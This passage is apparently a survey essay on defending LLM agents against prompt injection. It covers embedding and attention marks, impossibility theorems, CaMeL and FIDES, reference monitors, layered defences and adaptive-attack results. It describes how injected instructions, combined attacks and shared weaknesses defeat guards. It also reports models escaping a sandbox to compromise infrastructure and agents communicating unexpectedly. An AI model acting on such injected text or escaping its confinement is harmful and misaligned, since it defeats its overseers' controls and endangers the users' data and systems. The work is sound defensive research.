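Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model g as a function of two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d, and an unrelated request x, called a probe. The separation score compares the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is in the instructions:

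sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures the difference between two distributions of outputs, and E is the average over many tasks. A model that ignores the boundary between its inputs scores about 0. But a model that followed probes only when they appeared in the data would score high, even though it would be reversing the roles of instructions and data.

A simpler version of the score avoids this problem. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a text, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has almost certainly followed the probe. The score is the share of probes that the model does not follow when they appear in the data, out of those it follows when they appear in the instructions.

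Seven open models averaged 37.5% on 9,160 such tests. Fine-tuning raised their average to 95.5%, but it also reduced the share of probes they followed when they were supposed to, from 67.8% to 50.0%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3% without making it less useful, though the model still followed hundreds of probes in the data. GPT-4 had helped write the tests, which may have given it an advantage.

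These models are now old, but the measure has a limitation that would also apply to newer ones. It averages over harmless questions that nobody adapted to the model, so even a score of 99% would not guarantee that the model keeps instructions apart from data.

### Marking the two differently

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) groups the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, and no text an attacker types can undo the rotation.

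After ordinary fine-tuning with no examples of attacks, separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of standard models given the same training. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the researchers gave the injected tokens ordinary embeddings again, the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often. The rotation therefore helps, but it evidently does not make the model ignore every instruction in the data.

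*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) changes both the embeddings and the attention. Each token is labelled with one of four "rings": the developer's instructions, the model's own output, the user's input, or untrusted content. The model learns an embedding for each ring, and a penalty reduces attention from the user's tokens and the model's output to untrusted tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that attack success was near zero on four sets of tests and that general usefulness stayed about the same.

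Their training examples make the problem easier than it is in practice. Each malicious example labels only the injected sentence as untrusted and gives the surrounding document the same label as the user's input. The email assistant's software could not identify which sentence an attacker had added. If it labelled the whole email as untrusted, the model would tend to suppress the text the user wanted summarised.

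*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026) lets each attention head learn its own response to untrusted text. A gate between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight a head gives to tokens from each source, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a head would give equal weight to the user's request and a command injected into an email. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command, the request gets 91% of the weight and the command 9%. Other heads can keep their gates for the email high, so the model can still summarise it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains only 46,080 parameters.

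Shilov and colleagues tested this with an attacking model that practised against its targets. The table shows the highest success rate that any such attacker reached. The SecAlign defence trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

A fixed set of attacks had never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even without an added defence, so only the adaptive attacks revealed how weak it was. Attackers with full access to the model's weights could still defeat the gates, but to succeed in half of the cases they needed about three times as much computation as they did against the other versions.

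The gates also had drawbacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark set in dynamic environments, the Llama model completed 33.7% of tasks without the gates and 18.3% with them. In another test, the share of injected emails that GPT-OSS-20B warned the user about fell from 11% to 3% when the gates were added. ASIDE did worse on agent tasks. It left GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to call tools, even though three of ASIDE's inventors were on the team that adapted it.

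*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers an explanation for why such marks help. It trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to detect which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The more an injected command looked like the user's words by this measure, the more often the attack succeeded. Shilov and colleagues found that their gates made injected text look less like the user's.

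None of these designs comes with a guarantee. A gate is never exactly 0, and the penalty in Zhang and colleagues' design is finite, so some information from the attacker's text always gets through. Whether this information is enough to change a tool call depends on the trained weights, and nobody has proved a limit on its effect.

### The inseparability argument

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argued that models of the standard design can never have such a guarantee. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. If two untrusted texts u and u′ have the same meaning, the model must make the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to memory:

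u ≡ u′ implies control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

for every trusted instruction s. A request in plain English and the same request in an unusual encoding, for example, must lead to the same decision. The main theorem has three premises:

1. Untrusted text enters the computation that determines these decisions.
2. The model can work out where text came from only through internal states that trusted and untrusted text share, and it sometimes gets this wrong.
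3. Each meaning can be expressed in infinitely or astronomically many ways, and only training on a finite number of examples makes the model treat them alike.

The conclusion is that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

Premise 1 holds for any ordinary model that answers questions about a document. For premise 2, Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for the lowest possible error rate in guessing whether a state came from trusted or untrusted text:

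error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. At TV = 0.9, the best guess about which kind of text produced a state is wrong 5% of the time. Overlap is certain for single embeddings, because both kinds of text use words like "the". Pant and colleagues assume overlap for the later states, which also reflect the surrounding text. They measured how far apart the states were in one model, but their measure can give a moderate value even when two groups do not overlap.

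The proof depends mainly on premise 3. A model that sometimes mistakes the source of a text might still make the right decision every time, so the first two premises alone rule out very little. Premise 3 shows that good results on the training examples do not prove that the property holds for all other texts. But the proof then concludes that the property fails on some untested text, which does not follow. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums does not prove that it always adds correctly, yet engineers can prove this from the design of its circuits. Nobody can currently do the same for a large language model, but the theorem does not show that it is impossible.

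Pant and colleagues also conclude that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible, but their property, semantic-faithful control, differs from resistance to injection. A model that obeyed every emailed command, in whatever words or encoding, could have the property and still have no security. A model could also lack the property because an odd spelling changed its probability of refusing from 99.98% to 99.99%. In their experiment, two models refused the harmful request under all five attacks, and only the wording and length of the refusals changed. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly a violation. However, they cite other work in which adding meaningless text to a harmful request made models comply, which does violate the property.

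The theorem exempts architectures that enforce a separation, and Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among them. ASIDE avoids premise 2 because every data token carries a mark that an attacker cannot forge. But the model still learns how to respond to the mark from a finite number of examples, so the difficulty in premise 3 remains. The mark identifies an instruction as data but does not guarantee that the model will ignore it, and attacks on ASIDE still succeed.

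### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, published in April, study a different kind of defence, which rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Let f(x) be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt x is. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The defence is a function D that turns each prompt into another, and it may have three properties:

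- **Continuity:** small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to its rewritten version.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay as they are, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for all x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no defence can have all three properties if f is continuous and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

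In the simplest case, each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its harm score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. Utility preservation requires D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.499) = 0.499 and so on. These prompts approach 0.5, so by continuity their rewritten versions must approach D(0.5). Therefore D(0.5) = 0.5. This score is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete. In general, by the boundary theorem, some prompt z with a score of exactly τ must pass through unchanged.

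The damage in this example can be tiny. Let D(x) = 1 − x for every x above 0.5. The defence is still continuous, and it turns 0.7 into 0.3 and 1 into 0. The only prompt it fails to make safe is 0.5. If responses do no real harm until the score reaches 0.6, this failure does not matter. Bhatt and colleagues accept this and advise designers to set the threshold where responses are still harmless.

Their other theorems assume limits on how fast things change. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and D stretches distances by a factor of at most K. Then

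f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·dist(x, z)

In the example, L and K are both 1. The prompt 0.7 is 0.2 away from the boundary, so its rewritten version must score at least 0.3, and it scores exactly 0.3. The theorem limits how far below the threshold a defence can push nearby prompts, but those prompts may all still be safe.

The third theorem does leave some prompts unsafe. Let ℓ be the largest change in harm, per unit of distance moved, between any prompt and its rewritten version. If

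f(x) > τ + ℓ·(K + 1)·dist(x, z)

then D(x) is still unsafe. The reason is that D can move x by at most (K + 1)·dist(x, z), so it can lower the score by at most ℓ times that distance. No prompt in the example meets the condition, because ℓ is 1 for any defence that changes anything. The theorem matters when harm rises steeply in one direction and the defence moves prompts in another.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses, using a defence that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three points on the map would remain unsafe. All three did, as did 65 others. However, a defence that could jump up to eight steps across the map, and so was not continuous, left no point unsafe.

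#### Text, refusals and the trilemma

The theorems are correct, and Bhatt and colleagues checked them with Lean. It is unclear whether real defences meet the theorems' conditions. Text is discrete, so there is no prompt between two that differ by one character. If the only prompts in the example were 0.4 and 0.6, a defence could have all three properties by leaving 0.4 alone and turning 0.6 into 0.4. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous curve through a finite set of scores, and that their theorem applies to the curve. But the unchanged boundary point may then be at 0.5, where there is no prompt for an attacker to send.

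They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a defence that is complete and preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The defence turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u) and leaves D(u) unchanged, so both end up as D(u). Merging prompts does not mean the defence has failed. For example, a filter that replaces every harmful request with "Hello" merges all of them. The main drawback is that later software cannot distinguish an attack from a greeting, so any logging has to happen before the rewriting.

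A defence can also refuse abruptly. In the interval example, mapping every prompt at or above 0.5 to 0 preserves utility and is complete. Most practical filters have such a cut-off. They still need to recognise which prompts are harmful, and Ball and colleagues' theorems about filters that use little compute show that this can be hard for reasons unrelated to continuity.

### Separation by construction

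Neither result applies to a system that restricts the model from outside. Pant and colleagues exclude external controls, such as reference monitors, from their result, and Bhatt and colleagues cover only prompt rewriting.

A developer could separate instructions from data even inside a model by blocking all attention to untrusted text in the computation that chooses tool calls. An email could then have no influence on those calls, provided its length had no effect either. The model would have noninterference by design, but it could not use a date in the email to schedule a meeting.

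Prompt injection therefore results from letting a single model read untrusted text and then choose its actions freely, and is not an unavoidable property of language models. The same arrangement makes agents useful, but nobody has a guarantee against prompt injection for it, or a convincing proof that such a guarantee is impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past any separation of instructions from data that relies on the model, and the record so far supports this.

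Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that even perfect separation would not stop attacks that rely on false facts, such as the invented approval of a refund.

### Executable memory and SQL injection

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the attacks that led to the W⊕X defence, which make a computer run an attacker's data as code. By their account, containing those attacks took about three decades and many partial defences, from input length checks to programming languages that rule out the underlying errors. The analogy supports using several defences together. But W⊕X works because a processor runs instructions and reads data in separate operations, whereas a language model reads both in the same way.

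SQL, the standard language for database queries, offers a closer comparison. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's text into a command, an attacker can type text that the database reads as part of the command. Prepared statements prevent this. The website first sends the command with gaps for the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure before the gaps are filled, so the text cannot change that structure, whatever it contains.

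Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is misleading because it suggests that prompt injection has a similarly complete remedy. A language model has no internal boundary between a command and the values that fill it. This is true of the model itself, but a system built around a model can have such a boundary. In LLMbda's meeting-reminder agent, for example, the command is fixed except for the recipient's address. An attacker can still supply the wrong address, just as a visitor can enter a false one on a website that uses prepared statements.

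## What a guarantee can rest on, and whether secure parts make a secure whole

Every proof of security relies on an assumption. Prepared statements protect a database only if the database software works correctly, and Goldwasser and Micali's encryption relies on a problem in number theory being hard to solve. Christodorescu and colleagues write that for agents built on language models, it is "unclear what the security assumption could be". They argue that provable defences are very hard to build without a precise assumption.

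### Why a model is a poor thing to trust

A guarantee could rest on the assumption that the model behaves as its developers trained it to. However, developers have only a failure rate measured on test inputs, and attackers can choose other inputs. Encryption can also fail by chance, since an attacker might guess the key, but that chance can be calculated and reduced. A single guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸), and the owner can lower this probability by making the key longer.

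*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a model used as a guard has no formal specification of which actions it should allow, so engineers can't check it against one, as they can in principle with the code of an ordinary reference monitor. Models also compute with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a guard model might itself work around the policy, because models sometimes learn to earn rewards by cheating. The researchers think provable defences built on a guard model may be impossible.

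A partial remedy is to check the model's decisions against information from outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

### Assuming the worst of the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by several of the same researchers, proposes removing the model from the trusted computing base. The software around an agent should guard against the model as an operating system protects its files from a hostile program. It should block forbidden actions before they take effect, so that no breach occurs, whether the actions result from an injected instruction, a mistake, a backdoor or the model's own aims.

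The trusted computing base then consists of the host operating system, the sandbox, the security policy and the reference monitor, plus any software that tracks labels. The guarantee assumes that all of these work correctly and that the monitor checks every relevant action. This is an answer to Christodorescu and colleagues' question, because engineers know how to inspect ordinary software. But the guarantee also assumes the policy is right, and nobody can yet reliably derive a policy from a user's words.

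Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, state such assumptions explicitly. Their attacker is the model itself, which may be more intelligent than any person and knows all the safety rules. Before each action, the agent must express its intent in formal logic, and a solver checks this against the rules. The guarantee is that of a reference monitor, although they describe the result as trapping the model in a logical paradox. It assumes that the model cannot bypass the monitor, rewrite the rules or tamper with the solver. No attack succeeded in their two test scenarios, a series of bank transfers and a simulated theft of company data.

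The assumption that the monitor checks everything is easy to violate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers mistakenly exempted one. A hidden instruction could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys.

The monitor also has to check actions at a level where the policy can readily be applied. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about sending messages is hard to apply to a click. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites.

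### How CaMeL and FIDES work

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the policy before every tool call. For the email assistant, the plan might be to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the user the summary. A malicious email could make the summary wrong, but the plan has no step that sends a message.

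CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan, and that data reach a tool only if the policy allows data from that source. This holds as long as the interpreter has no flaws like the one Garby and colleagues found. CaMeL does not guarantee that the quarantined model reports the text correctly.

The plan may also leave the choice of action to untrusted text. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and two attacks succeeded this way. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

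*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model chooses its steps as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the model needs information from the contents, it can query an isolated model, and FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed form.

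Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The isolated model first answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details into a new variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can create a false meeting this way, but has only one bit of influence over what the main model does next, and the policy has to permit acting on that bit. The main model can also read a variable in full, but the policy checks then restrict what it can do.

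For secrets, FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Let g be the combined effect on stored data of the tool calls that the agent actually made. For any two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, that look the same to the attacker, the results of those calls must also look the same:

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

Explicit secrecy holds the agent's calls fixed, whereas noninterference also covers how the agent chose them. An agent violates explicit secrecy if it copies a bank balance into a public file. It does not violate it by creating a public file named "A" if the balance is above £10,000 and "B" otherwise, although the name reveals something about the balance. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because noninterference would in effect forbid the agent from taking public actions after reading a secret. Their definition also leaves out timing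 and treats the model as deterministic.

For integrity, the policies in their tests required certain tool calls, such as payments, to come from a trusted context, but did not require the details of those calls to be trusted.

### What the guarantees cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has tasks in four settings: office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The table gives each setting equal weight and leaves out injections that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful.

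| Agent | Successful injections, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Compared with an agent that has no checks, FIDES completes fewer tasks, by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. They call this loss modest, but with o1 the completion rate falls from 84% to 61%, which users would probably notice.

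Reports disagree on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. In another rerun, *The LLMbda Calculus* found that far fewer tasks succeeded with CaMeL's policy checks on. Both reruns come from researchers promoting their own designs, and the SecureClaw rerun required adapting CaMeL's software to the benchmark. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, also found a substantial drop in performance.

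AgentDojo may understate how much defences in general reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on its own benchmark, whose tasks require the agent to adjust more as it works. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks under attack on each benchmark. Most of the defended agents completed more than half on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence built on GPT-4o caused a sharp drop in task completion. Meta's SecAlign, which trains the model itself, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn.

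### Whether security has to cost usefulness

Costa and colleagues' classification of tasks helps to separate avoidable losses of utility from unavoidable ones. They call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data are. "Summarise my emails and send the summary to my manager" is data independent, while "do what this file says" is not. In principle, FIDES should complete every data-independent task under the policies they used.

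| Setting | Data-independent tasks | Completed by FIDES with o1 | Completed by an unprotected agent with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 95% | 64.5% | 70.0% |
| Travel | 90% | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| Banking | 56% | 56.2% | 96.2% |
| Slack | 57% | 54.3% | 87.6% |

In banking and Slack tasks, FIDES is already close to the limit its rules set, so a better model would help little there, although an agent can pass some of the tasks beyond that limit by guessing. In office work and travel, FIDES is far below the limit, so better models should help. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 raised its travel score from 41% to 68%.

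Some of the remaining task failures are unavoidable. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the agent cannot tell a genuine bill from a forged one. It must pay both or neither, for the same reason that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's agent could not handle every refund correctly. No design can avoid this without more information, such as a signature, a list of known payees or the user's approval. Costa and colleagues gave their agent little such information. For instance, if any attack in AgentDojo used the body of an email, they labelled all email bodies untrusted, including those from the user's coworkers. A company that can verify who sent its emails might see fewer failures.

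*The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for its own banking agent. But that agent treats the payment details in a file as trusted, and it completed fewer tasks without this exception. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers put the same kind of payment outside their threat model. Deciding which untrusted data the agent may act on still involves a trade-off between security and usefulness.

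### Whether software can confine a capable model

Some critics object that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in whatever software confines it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

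*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the controls in this incident did not follow established security principles. The system failed to check some outgoing requests, let supposedly separate runs exchange information, and gave the agents more network access than they needed. On this view, the incident shows that the implementation was incomplete, not that confinement is futile. The paper adds that explicit policies can be read and analysed, and that whatever a policy forbids stays forbidden when a designer tightens it.

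The reply is correct, since an escape through an unchecked route does not refute a theorem that assumes there are no such routes. But one could give the same reply after any escape, so the assumption is useful only if someone can show beforehand that a particular system satisfies it. The paper concedes that this is difficult when confinement depends on large, general-purpose services, and Anderson rejected GCOS III as a reference monitor for much the same reason. Capable models make the requirement stricter, because they may find flaws that human testers have missed. The case for confinement is therefore strongest for small monitors with few outside connections.

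### Proofs that combine

Proving that each part of an agent is secure does not by itself prove that the whole agent is secure. For example, secure encryption may reveal the length of a message. This is often harmless, but if another program compresses messages before they are encrypted, the length depends on how repetitive the contents are. An eavesdropper can then learn something about the contents from the length, even though both programs are working correctly.

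Cryptographers therefore value definitions of security that still hold when protocols are combined. The best known is universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. The designer first describes an ideal service, in which a fully trusted party performs the task. A protocol is secure if every attack on it has a counterpart against the ideal service, such that no efficient outside program can distinguish the two situations. The outside program chooses the inputs, reads the outputs and may exchange messages with the attacker, so it represents anything else running at the same time. A designer can then prove that a large system is secure when it uses the ideal service, and the system remains secure when the real protocol replaces that service.

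Nobody has an equivalent for general-purpose agents, partly because nobody can write down what the ideal assistant would do. Villa and colleagues avoid this difficulty by taking the predicate φ, which determines whether a result is acceptable, as given. Their theorem concerns a system in which one model proposes a result and a second model accepts or rejects it. The proposing model is responsible for one requirement, such as being helpful, and the checking model for another, such as being harmless. If the models do their own jobs with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂ when there is no attacker, the theorem gives

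p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

for the combined system. With an attacker whose advantages against the two models are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of an unacceptable result is at most

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ε₁ + ε₂

Such errors are negligible in cryptography, so adding them does no harm, but they are not negligible for language models. If each of the four terms is 1%, the combined system may fail 4% of the time. If a designer joined 50 parts that each contributed 2%, and the errors added up in the same way, the bound on the failure rate would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

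The proof also misses the case where the proposing model writes helpful summaries that always include the user's account number, and the checking model correctly rejects every one. Both models do their jobs perfectly, so the theorem implies that the combined system is perfect too, but the user never receives a summary. The theorem holds only if a justified refusal is acceptable under φ.

### Layers that fail together

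Villa and colleagues' bound adds the errors because both models have to work correctly. Designers more often hope to multiply errors by using several defences, each able to stop an attack on its own. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get past both. But if both filters miss the same attacks, 1% still get past.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, and a share s of all attacks gets past every layer because of a common weakness. If the layers otherwise fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past k layers is

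s + (1 − s)·qᵏ, where q = (0.1 − s)/(1 − s)

| Attacks that exploit a common weakness | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a common weakness of s = 1%, five layers let through about 1,000 times as many attacks as the independent calculation predicts. Adding layers cannot reduce the share of attacks that get through below s. An attacker who discovers the common weakness can use it every time, so s underestimates that attacker's success rate.

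Defensive layers built from language models are likely to share weaknesses, because developers train many models on similar data and the layers often read the same text from an attacker. A reference monitor made of ordinary code fails for different reasons, which is an argument for combining it with a trained model. But if a language model writes the monitor's policy from text that an attacker can influence, one attack may defeat both layers.

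Layers that fail independently add little protection if an attacker can work on each one separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks developed separately against a model and its guard got past both when combined. If two layers each fail independently on 1% of attempts, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see when each layer fails and combine the successful attacks needs about 200.

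In the Hugging Face incident, several controls depended on the same software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents left their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in it. The software had also let supposedly separate runs exchange information. Human judgement was another layer of control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

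### Agents that influence one another

Using one agent to check another assumes that the second will behave as it does on its own. That may be false if the two can exchange messages, and designers do not always know when they can. OpenAI found that its agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident.

Suppose that two agents each break the rules 2% of the time when tested alone. If they act independently, both break the rules in 0.04% of cases. If the first influences the second, so that the second breaks the rules 40% of the time when the first does, both break them in 0.8% of cases, 20 times as often. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference.

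Universal composability deals with this problem by requiring a component to be secure whatever the rest of the system does. For an agent, the guarantee would have to cover every message another agent might send it. A reference monitor that assumes nothing about the model can give such a guarantee for the actions it forbids, but not for harm that agents cause together through permitted actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL from single agents to groups. In its tests, most of the loss in completed tasks came from protecting the individual agents, and extending the protection to the group generally reduced task completion only a little further.

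## What testing can and cannot show

FIDES and CaMeL let no attacks through when researchers tested them with their policy checks on. But GPT-OSS-20B, with no added defence, had also resisted every attack in a set of fixed attacks before Shilov and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded against it up to 97% of the time. The designs of FIDES and CaMeL at least give a reason to expect that no attacks will succeed. For most agents in use, test results are the only evidence of security.

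### Herley's asymmetry

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) develops Anderson's point about tiger teams. One successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks proves that it is secure. This is because "secure" means that certain bad outcomes will never happen, which nobody can observe.

No observation can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary for security. Refuting it would require a system known to be secure without the precaution, and nobody can establish by observation that a system is secure. Herley went fifteen years without trouble using a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer. This does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because an attack may still come.

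Precautions therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no evidence can justify dropping one. Herley cites a calculation that someone who used a different random password for each of 100 accounts, as advised, would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

The asymmetry remains even with proofs, because proofs start from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack can show that a proof was wrong to assume attackers cannot solve some problem, but no observation can show that it was wrong to assume they can do something, such as steal a file of passwords.

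The best reply uses distinctions that Herley also draws. The argument applies to claims that a precaution is necessary, or that it improves security in some unspecified way. It does not apply to claims that certain precautions are sufficient against a stated attacker, because one successful attack refutes such a claim. Every guarantee in this field has that form. Claims about improvement also become testable once they include the conditions and the expected difference, for example that agents with a certain monitor will leak less often than agents without it when both read the same thousand emails.

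No number of observations proves a law of physics either, yet physicists reasonably trust laws that have survived serious attempts to refute them. But surviving a test is good evidence of security only if the testers searched about as well as a real attacker would, because an attacker, unlike nature, looks for the one input on which a defence fails.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that testers draw 300 attacks at random from some collection and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

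(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

In general, if n attacks all fail, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n. A bound of one in a million would take about three million failed attacks, and testing could never establish a bound as low as the 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing an encryption key.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose that a model obeys every email with a certain odd phrasing and ignores all others, and that one in 10,000 attacks in the collection has this phrasing. There is a 97% chance that none of the 300 tests will include it. The testers would then correctly report an attack success rate below 1%, but an attacker who discovers the phrasing would succeed every time.

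Repeated attempts cause another difficulty, because they may not be independent, as the earlier calculation for 100 malicious emails assumed. Let pᵢ be the chance that one try succeeds in situation i. If it stays the same from try to try, the success rate within k tries is the average over all situations of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in every situation, at least one of 100 tries in the same situation will succeed 63% of the time, as before. If the attack instead always succeeds in 1% of situations and never in the rest, that figure is only 1%. The success rate for a single try is 1% in both cases, so it does not determine what a persistent attacker can achieve. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than either calculation suggests.

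### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested how much published results depend on the choice of attacks. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, Meta SecAlign had reported 2% on AgentDojo, and Data Sentinel had reported missing almost no attacks.

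| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
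| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The same team ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Collectively, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A defence that withstands the best automated attack may therefore still fail against people. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

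The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them with different tasks and attacks. They are also a poor guide to how much effort a real attack would take. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, and the attacker could see the filters' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. Some of these defences may make attacks considerably harder, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers. All twelve defences depend on how a trained model responds to text, so their failure is not evidence against reference monitors made of ordinary code.

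### More attacks, weaker defence

Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to test it, can also supply training data. Developers gather the attacks that worked and train the agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a stronger agent, using two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

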